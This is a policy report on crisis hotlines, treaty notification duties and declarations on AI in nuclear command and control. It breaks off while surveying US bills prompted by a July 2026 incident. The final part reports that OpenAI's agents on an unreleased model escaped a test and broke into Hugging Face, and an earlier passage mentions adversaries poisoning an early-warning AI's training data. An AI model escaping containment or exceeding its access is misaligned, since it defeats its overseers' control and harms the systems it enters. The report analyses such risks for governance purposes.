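On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China detained its 24 crew members. The two countries had agreed on a hotline between their presidents a few years earlier. *Paradigms, Precedents, and Prospects*, a naval study, describes another agreement, made between their defence departments in 1998, to consult about military safety at sea.

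Neither arrangement helped. American officials tried repeatedly to reach the Chinese leadership and got no response. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that at the most serious moments "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". Ordinary diplomacy secured the crew's release after 11 days, when the American ambassador delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

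China's refusal to take Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon in February 2023 was more deliberate. The equipment worked, and the officials knew who was calling and why. China's defence ministry later said publicly that it had declined the call because the United States had used force to bring the balloon down and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China has also cut communications to express displeasure. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It did not agree to resume high-level military contacts until November 2023. A government that treats a channel as a favour is likely to withdraw it when relations are worst and the other side most needs it.

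One explanation is that the two countries disagree about what their forces may do. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, argued against copying the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the world's oceans, but American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea are irreconcilable, according to a summary of his case on the website UNCLOS Debate. The United States considers its surveillance flights near the Chinese coast lawful, and China objects to them. From Beijing's point of view, a procedure that makes the flights safer also makes them easier to continue. Pedrozo also argued that China lacked a navy with global reach and that the United States should not treat it as an equal, which is less convincing now.

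In September 2026, China and the United States promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, alongside their agreement on an AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that China's one-page statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to make the calmer relationship between the two leaders last. He may be right, but China already had working lines in 2001 and 2023, so a new memorandum would improve on them only if it addressed whether each side answers, for instance by requiring both to acknowledge messages immediately whatever the state of relations.

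### Lines in daily use

The busiest hotlines are less famous. When American and Russian aircraft were flying missions over Syria, officers at the two countries' air operations centres used a shared line to keep the aircraft apart. Miller cites press reports that they used it as often as ten or twelve times a day in 2017, when relations between their governments were very poor. North and South Korea also use their line every day for routine business, except when the North interrupts it during periods of tension.

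The officers talking about Syria had practical reasons to answer calls. They were discussing aircraft already in the air, and an officer who ignored a call might have lost one of his own pilots. They could also answer without conceding that the other country had any right to be in Syria. When Austin called about the balloon, it was already in the sea, so the conversation could only have been about blame.

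This distinction explains much of the history. The Liberty message also concerned forces on the move, and it gave Moscow information it could act on. But the distinction doesn't explain every case. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which prepared to retaliate, yet the two countries reportedly did not activate their hotline. Miller notes that others had described the line between their foreign ministries as moribund. Staff who have not used a line for years may not think of it in the few minutes when it would help.

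Several kinds of contact are safer than one. A commenter on *Call Me Maybe* observes that when two governments have publicly frozen relations, using the hotline would contradict the message they are trying to send. Middle-ranking officials who know their counterparts can still explain what a president meant by an angry speech. These officials need to have met beforehand, which takes time but little money.

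The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement combined operational rules with this kind of regular contact. It followed years of dangerous manoeuvres. In May 1968, for example, a Soviet bomber making close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. In a 2008 instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the US Navy said the agreement had "greatly reduced friction" between the fleets. The navy was judging its own programme, but it also faced the consequences if the procedures failed.

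### Cyber channels

Cyber incidents resemble AI incidents more closely than naval incidents do, because the victim often cannot tell who is responsible. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on links between their computer emergency teams, between their nuclear risk reduction centres, and between senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin. If an attack seemed to come from the other country, officials could ask about it before responding.

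On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, the Obama administration used the link between the risk reduction centres to warn Moscow about intrusions into American election systems. Russian hackers had been at work for months, and stolen Democratic emails continued to appear online until the vote. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign. The link had been set up to resolve misunderstandings, and there was none in this case, so at most it let Washington deliver a threat privately and be sure that Moscow had received it.

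The United States and China reached a cyber agreement in September 2015. They promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and planned regular ministerial talks and a hotline to use when one side was unhappy with the other's response to a request for help. They had still not set up the hotline in June 2016, when they agreed to create it by September. The talks lapsed after 2017, and neither government is publicly known to have used the hotline in an emergency. The arrangement depended on both presidents wanting a better relationship, and it weakened once that was no longer true.

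The United Nations opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024. Governments can list a diplomat and a technical expert, and more than 100 have named someone. UN staff send test messages every six months to check that the contacts still reply. These tests take little effort and find addresses that no longer work, but a reply to a scheduled test doesn't show that the contact would answer an unexpected message. Only governments can use the directory, so OpenAI could not have used it to find out whom to contact about the Australian Medicare portal.

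### Duties to notify other states

Unlike hotlines, which governments can choose not to use, some treaties require them to share information. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have notified each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and they still do, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). Russia and China have a similar agreement, as do India and Pakistan. The Hague Code of Conduct extends the practice to 145 states, though China is not one of them.

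In *Confidence-building measures*, a Stanford dissertation, Ling (2012) models honest launch notices between rivals as the result of a trade-off. A state that gives notice loses the chance to exploit surprise but avoids an accident, so rivals can exchange informative notices when an accident would do enough harm compared with what surprise would gain. Test launches fit this well, since a surprise test achieves very little and a misread one could start a war. Ling argues that the usual explanations for cooperation fail here, because rivals don't share enough interests to notify each other automatically and fear of losing future cooperation isn't enough to keep them honest.

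These agreements cover only the events that negotiators anticipated. India's agreement with Pakistan did not apply to the cruise missile that India launched by accident in 2022, because it covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. A notice can also get lost inside the government that receives it. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated before the mistake became clear.

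The closest precedent for a duty to report AI incidents to other countries is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith" if an accident may send a significant radioactive release across a border. Reactor four at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention that September. They could agree within months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines for such notices in 1985.

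In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there and never sent a notice under the convention. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the event fell below the notification threshold. European governments knew something had happened because their own instruments detected it, but they have no equivalent instruments for detecting an AI agent that escapes in another country.

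The International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, require governments to assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours and to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities. The WHO's office in China learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply to such requests within 24 hours.

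The 24-hour deadline for notification is weaker than it sounds, because it starts only when a government finishes its own assessment. However, the regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. An AI agreement could similarly let a recipient of notifications ask about an incident it has heard of elsewhere, and require the other side to answer by a fixed time. Governments would then gain less by keeping quiet.

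### Whether anyone has measured the effect

No sound study shows how much hotlines reduce the risk of war. *Call Me Maybe* found little empirical evidence and leaves open whether they raise or lower the risk of escalation. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and international organisations among pairs of rivals from 1945 to 2006, but its five-point scale rates how effective each measure should be, not how well it worked. Ling's dissertation includes the first quantitative test of whether the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced dangerous naval incidents, but that test covers only one agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement in the same month as their first major limits on nuclear arms, so better relations could have made their captains more careful without it.

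Comparing rivals that have hotlines with those that don't can mislead because of the selection problem. Rivals who already want calm are more likely to build hotlines and answer them, and they are also less likely to fight. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of rivals, 40 are fairly calm and 60 are hostile. A crisis leads to fighting in 10 percent of the calm pairs and 40 percent of the hostile ones, and hotlines have no effect. Thirty of the calm pairs build a hotline, but only 10 of the hostile pairs do. In a crisis, 7 of the 40 pairs with a hotline would fight (17.5 percent), compared with 21 of the 60 without one (35 percent). A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that hotlines halve the risk of fighting.

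The comparison can also be biased against hotlines. Miller points out that most hotlines connect pairs of nuclear-armed states, and governments presumably build them where they most fear a crisis. If dangerous pairs are more likely to have a hotline, simply comparing pairs with and without one can make a useful hotline look ineffective. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the comparison is weak evidence either for or against hotlines.

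Researchers have made more progress in resolving the same doubt about ceasefires. These agreements last longer when they include demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions for settling disputes, even after controlling for how destructive the war was and how decisively one side won. This suggests that an agreement's terms can help peace last, and don't merely reflect how much the parties wanted it. But most of these measures demand far more of governments than a hotline does, so the result is weak evidence about hotlines.

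Evidence from a single crisis avoids part of the selection problem, because we can follow each step without comparing different pairs of countries. Johnson's denial on 6 June led Moscow to question its own ships and then drop an accusation, although Moscow had to be willing to check. The selection problem therefore greatly weakens the claim that hotlines keep the peace, but does much less to weaken the narrower claim that a prompt, checkable message can correct a particular error between governments that don't want a war.

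*Call Me Maybe* suggests randomly assigning teams to a simulated crisis with or without a working hotline and repeating the exercise many times. According to the paper, no such experiment was known. Random assignment would remove the selection problem, but players in a game risk nothing and may be more willing to pick up the phone than a general under pressure from an angry president in a real crisis.

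The same study estimates the value of a hotline that could survive a nuclear war. It assumes a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war and a 20 percent chance that such a war would escalate from about one million deaths to one billion. If the hotline prevented one escalation in a thousand, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. That is a large benefit for a modest piece of equipment, but nobody has measured the one-in-a-thousand figure. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a message makes matters worse, as Kosygin's nearly did.

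## Declarations on AI in military and nuclear command

In 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile, and Russian leaders had a few minutes to notice that nothing else was coming. Since 2022, governments have issued several declarations promising that people will keep making such judgements as armed forces adopt AI. Unlike a hotline, which has equipment that officials can test, a declaration consists only of its wording, and the wordings differ more than they first appear to.

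### How AI could contribute to a mistaken launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, computers, communications and procedures through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. AI could be used in early warning, in preparing options for a leader, or in the launch procedure.

Early-warning systems with software much simpler than AI have produced false alarms. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was relying on a general idea of how a nuclear war would start, which software trained only to recognise launches would lack.

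A modern AI system might well have recognised the sunlight, but engineers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train or test one on. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that a system could do well in simulations and still struggle in actual operations. They add that an adversary could corrupt the training data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular threat, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis.

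Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm will be false, even with very good software. Suppose sensors record 1,000 ambiguous events a year and the software wrongly classifies one in 1,000 of them as an attack. That produces about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is also one in 1,000, and the software would certainly detect it, an alarm has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

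Governments deal with this problem by checking one kind of sensor against another. In a hypothetical example, a separate radar system wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors. A double alarm then has about a 50 percent chance of being real. But if the same AI model interprets both sets of data, it may make the same mistake twice. If it wrongly confirmed half of its own false alarms, a double alarm would be real only about one time in 500, while the officers on duty would believe that two systems had agreed. Using one model throughout the chain could therefore be dangerous even if the model were more accurate than anything it replaced.

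AI could also change how much time leaders have to decide. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and once officers have detected and assessed it, a president might have less than ten minutes to choose a response. Faster analysis could give the president more of that half hour. But Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned in November 2026 that it could instead shorten the whole decision and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The outcome depends largely on whether commanders use the minutes they save to deliberate or expect an answer sooner, and a government that thinks its rival has become faster will feel pressure to answer sooner.

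People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers, who had about a minute to decide, fired. A British inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. The soldiers controlled the decision to fire, in the ordinary sense, but their control did not prevent the error.

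The easiest danger to describe is in the launch procedure, where software might send an order that no leader gave. Few governments would openly defend such a design. But AI is already in use further up the chain. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander was referring to the analysis of large streams of data. That doesn't establish that AI takes part in missile warning or launch, but it does suggest that a promise about only the final order would not cover most of the areas AI is moving into.

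### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the first of these promises together in 2022, for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the information a leader receives.

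In February 2023, the United States proposed a broader Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, states should have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The first draft repeated the nuclear promise of 2022, but the final version, from November 2023, left it out. This probably made the declaration easier to join, but it left nuclear command, the most dangerous use, unaddressed. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

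The nuclear wording appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, a document from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the blueprint. China attended the summit but declined to endorse it.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. The two leaders agreed on it even though their officials were not holding talks on reducing nuclear risks. China had ended those talks that July, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

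Support for the summit declarations then fell. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China did not.

| Text | Who joined | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
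| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Military AI in general; no nuclear clause in the final version |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Military AI in general, plus the nuclear wording of 2022 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
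| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Whole systems of nuclear command, control and communications |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries, without the United States or China | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | China, Russia, United States | Nuclear risk in general; nothing on AI |

### The votes at the United Nations

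The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually called resolution 80/23, was its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and went further than any of these statements. Member states demanded human control and oversight over all nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. They urged nuclear states that had not yet done so to publish policies confirming this and stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They also asked those states to tell other governments, voluntarily and as far as national security allowed, how they carry out the policy.

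In autumn 2025, a committee of all member states approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

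The three Western powers' vote was odd, since they had volunteered much the same promise three years earlier. According to Mennesson and Harjani, the three states said the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. The resolution indeed mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did, and Pakistan complained that the text ignored the risks outside command systems and the differences in how states run those systems.

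Mennesson and Harjani infer that nuclear states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. If they are right, the vote is indirect evidence that such resolutions have some force, because states would have little reason to oppose one that could have no effect. But governments also vote against resolutions because of who wrote them, and the nuclear states have long resented other countries' attempts to set rules for their arsenals. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, also withheld support, abstaining because it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

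The United States had also reversed its position on military AI in general. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) with American support. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. When a similar resolution came before the committee in 2025, 166 states voted for it and the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare quotes the American delegation's objection to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. A new administration had taken office in January 2025, between the two votes, and a declaration that depends on one president's outlook may not last under the next.

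Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the agenda again for the Assembly's 2026 session. Other meetings that year showed little movement among the nuclear powers. The NPT review conference in April and May failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that separate talks in November on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the text.

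At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, citing the risks of AI. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), so the demand came only from states without nuclear command systems.

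### What the three presidents signed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The official text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four numbered points concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons.

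The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the declaration to manage those risks. Any of the three could still raise AI in the dialogue.

AI did come up when Xi met Trump alone that day, according to the Chinese government's account, summarised in Nikkei Asia's *APEC live* (2026). Bessent afterwards described a promise to have a human involved before any major military operation, but so far the promise rests on one official's account of a conversation. If both governments put it in writing, it would be broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional war, but weaker because it requires human involvement rather than human control.

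### What "the decision to use nuclear weapons" leaves out

The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on is the best known of these promises, and the only one on nuclear decisions that includes China. Read closely, it rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own authority. It does not clearly rule out any of the following:

- software that decides which radar and satellite signals an officer sees
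- a model that estimates how likely it is that an attack has begun
- a program that draws up the possible responses, ranks them and leaves some out
- an assistant that drafts the advice a general reads to the president
- an automatic order to move bombers or missile launchers to higher alert, which is not yet "use"

Imagine that a model examines 40 signals, discards 36 as noise and labels the other four as missiles, with 96 percent confidence. It then lists three responses, all of which involve striking back before the missiles land, because waiting scored too low to be included. The president has six minutes and picks the first. Even if the four signals came from a flock of birds, both governments could truthfully say that they had kept their promise, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons.

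The word "human" is also imprecise. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the best-known example of a "dead hand", in the 1980s. By most accounts it was not fully automatic. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had broken off, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. A human would still have made the decision, but it is harder to say whether a junior officer who has lost touch with everyone, and whose instruments all indicate an attack, is in control of anything.

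The 2022 wording does better on most of the list, because filtering signals and ranking options are ways of informing a decision. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", so a ministry that wanted to automate a step could classify it as routine. "Involvement" is also weak, since a person who watches a screen is involved. The Assembly's version covers the most, but the nuclear powers refused it. The Assembly's version also credits the 2022 wording to France and Britain alone, although the United States had joined them.

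The narrow promise has two advantages. It avoids claiming that humans control every step, which would have been false from the start because computers have processed missile warnings since the Cold War. It is also clear, since a government that connected a model directly to its missiles would plainly be breaking it. But it covers only the use of AI that governments were least tempted by anyway, so it would be a mistake to treat it as covering the whole problem.

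A more useful declaration would specify what the human can do. For example, states could promise that the person deciding will see data from at least two sensors that no single AI model has interpreted, and will always have the option to wait. American officers had something like this on 9 November 1979, when their computers displayed a massive Soviet attack. They checked the radars and satellites directly, saw no sign of an attack, and found that data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

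### Why outsiders cannot check

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed inspectors to visit bases and count the warheads on a missile, but it never gave them a way to inspect a human's role in a decision. Satellites can photograph missiles, but the human role consists of software, written procedures and habits, and a government has good reasons to hide the first two.

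Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. No government will show a rival exactly how its command system works, including what makes an order valid, because the rival would then know how to disrupt it. Mennesson and Harjani observe that nuclear states have always been reluctant to disclose details of these systems. They also list the meaning of "human control" and "oversight" among the questions still to settle.

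Full access wouldn't solve the problem, because software is easy to change. Engineers could show inspectors a version that waits for a person's approval and install another one later. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, but inspectors would still need access to confirm that the computers in the bunker were running that program and that no other machine was connected.

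Even if software works as declared, an inspector with the complete source code could not tell how officers use it. An officer in one command post might study the evidence for four minutes and sometimes reject the computer's assessment, while another elsewhere, using the same software, might press "confirm" within five seconds every time.

Records of past drills are weak evidence that officers exercise their own judgement. If officers accepted the computer's advice in 990 of 1,000 drills, the advice may have been good or the officers may have approved it without thinking. A government could find out by slipping 50 false warnings into the drills and counting how many the officers catch. Catching 45 would show that their judgement adds something, but catching only five would not. The test is a cheap and valuable way for a government to check its own officers, but a rival would have little reason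 to believe the published result, because the government could have told the officers beforehand which warnings were false.

Outsiders sometimes learn the truth in other ways, such as through leaks, budgets and defectors, but this can take a long time. Perimeter went into service in the mid-1980s, and Western analysts described it publicly only in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Washington would have learned very little from a Soviet promise of human control in 1986, and changes in the technology since then have not made such promises easier to check.

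### Whether the declarations are worth having

Declarations can be useful even if compliance can't be verified. Later documents tend to reuse wording that leaders have approved. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly quoted the Biden–Xi sentence and urged other states to make similar declarations, so a government that now automates its launch orders will have to explain why it departed from wording that China and the United States both accepted. The sentence may be most useful to cautious officials inside ministries, as Horowitz and Scharre suggested of such statements, because colleagues of the people proposing a dangerous design are usually the first to hear of it.

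Declarations can also lead to binding agreements. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and provided for inspections. The declaration gave both governments a shared starting point that neither had to defend at home, though a change of leadership in Moscow surely mattered more.

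The best argument on the other side is that governments can reaffirm the same sentence in almost any circumstances, so it does not restrain them much. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, including Russia, repeated it in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month, and its leaders later hinted at using nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated the sentence again in Shenzhen.

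No state has given anything up for the AI declarations. Britain and France describe human control as their long-standing policy, so the promise required no change in what they did. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a paper from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit even the more demanding UN resolution.

The promises may still be worth something, because governments may later be more tempted to automate launches. In 2026 no nuclear power seems to gain much by letting a machine order a launch. If rivals acquire faster missiles, or weapons that could destroy a country's leadership in minutes, an automatic response will look more attractive, and a promise that was easy to keep in 2024 would begin to require restraint. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably break the promise,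 but one that merely found automation convenient might keep it to avoid embarrassment. The declarations are most likely to matter in the second case, and they would matter more if they covered warning and advice, where convenience is the usual motive for automation.

### Steps that would give the promises substance

Published doctrine is the simplest addition. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. Britain's policy on military AI, published the same year, promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI in its strategic systems. That is more candid than most such policies because it acknowledges that AI may be used in those systems. Neither document explains which tasks AI may perform. A government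 could publish a list of permitted and forbidden tasks, for example allowing missile tracking but forbidding the ranking of strike options, without revealing anything about its codes or networks.

Domestic law is harder to reverse than doctrine. In the defence act for the 2025 financial year, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy covers only the final step, not the earlier ones, and carries no penalty. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2023, which did not pass, would have gone further by banning government spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. A spending ban gives auditors something to check and makes officials worry about the personal consequences of breaking it.

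A safety review can find problems that a declaration would not. In the early 1990s an American commission under former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick studied how to prevent an unauthorised launch, and the navy later fitted coded locks to its missile submarines. Congress ordered another independent review of nuclear safety in 2021. Reviewers could examine every point where AI affects the command system, insert false warnings into drills, and measure how often officers recognise them as false. The results would stay secret, but a government could announce that it had carried out the review and invite others to do the same. Each government would benefit from its own review even if the others cheated, because a false alarm in its warning system is dangerous whatever its rivals are doing.

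Joint exercises let rivals see a little of each other's human procedures. The most relevant example dates from the end of 1999, when American and Russian officials worried that computers unable to handle the year 2000 might produce false missile warnings. For about three weeks, Russian officers sat beside American ones at an air force base in Colorado, watching data from the American warning system, with a direct line to Moscow. The system detected short-range missiles that Russia was firing at Chechnya, and officers from both countries could see at once what they were.

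Officers from China, Russia and the United States could do the same with invented data. They would work through a false alarm in which an AI system gives a wrong assessment with high confidence, and each delegation would show at what point a person could stop the process. The exercise would prove nothing about the real systems, but each country would learn which questions the others' officers ask before they believe a computer. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen would be a natural place to arrange it. Davenport quotes an American official as saying that the United States had already offered Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers proposals on transparency and risk reduction earlier in 2026. Diplomats could not confirm that Washington had delivered anything in writing.

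What followed the experiment in Colorado suggests that speed would matter. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to make the arrangement permanent, with a joint centre in Moscow where both countries would share warning data. Their officials then argued over taxes and legal liability, relations worsened, and the centre never opened.

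## What has to be ready before an incident

The joint warning centre in Moscow never opened because officials had left hard questions until after the presidents' agreement. American lawmakers had a similar problem in 2026. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, House members introduced two bills on advanced AI. Neither had become law by the end of November.

### What followed the July 2026 incident

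The table counts days from 21 July, when OpenAI made its disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days | Groundwork before the incident | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | 2 | No public draft, but California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar duty in 2024 | In committee in late November |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | 2 | Discussion draft of 4 June | Not passed; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
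| 29 July | Agreement for METR to investigate OpenAI's agents | 8 | None known | Investigation complete |
| 24 August | Proposal to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act | 34 | None known | No revised bill text by late November |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill | 44 | None known | No vote known |
| 9 September | Two California laws on independent assessors and auditors | 50 | Bills pending since February 2025 | Signed, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
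| 10 September | News of Senate talks on a safety bill | 51 | None known | At a standstill by 29 September |
| 25 September | US–China agreement on an incident channel | 66 | None known | No public sign that it operates |
| 9 October | White House demand for immediate disclosure | 80 | None known | No published reporting process |
| 16 October | Federal guidance on incident readiness | 87 | Instruction of July 2025, workshop of May 2026 | Published, voluntary |

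The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The order would depend on what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a risky model action that the developer did not intend. A developer that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

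The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents, which ran on an unreleased model, escaped from a test.

The FRONTIER Act was better prepared. Its sponsors took it from a broader draft that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that draft in June. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, asked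 for new language on containing models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The sponsors still had to settle whether federal rules should override stricter state ones. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand, but she had not yet published new bill text.

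The September bill on AI agents would require less. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that it would give NIST, the federal standards institute, a year to write security standards for organisations that use agents. They would cover tamper-proof logs and a running inventory of every agent. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

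Senate talks on an AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that a bill might appear the following week. Senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on three rival proposals from other senators: a shutdown bill from Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. By 29 September the main talks had stopped, and the two lead negotiators told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall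 out in Senate*, that no committee would act before the November election.

The House had a similar bottleneck. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor for a vote by mid-September.

### What the pattern supports

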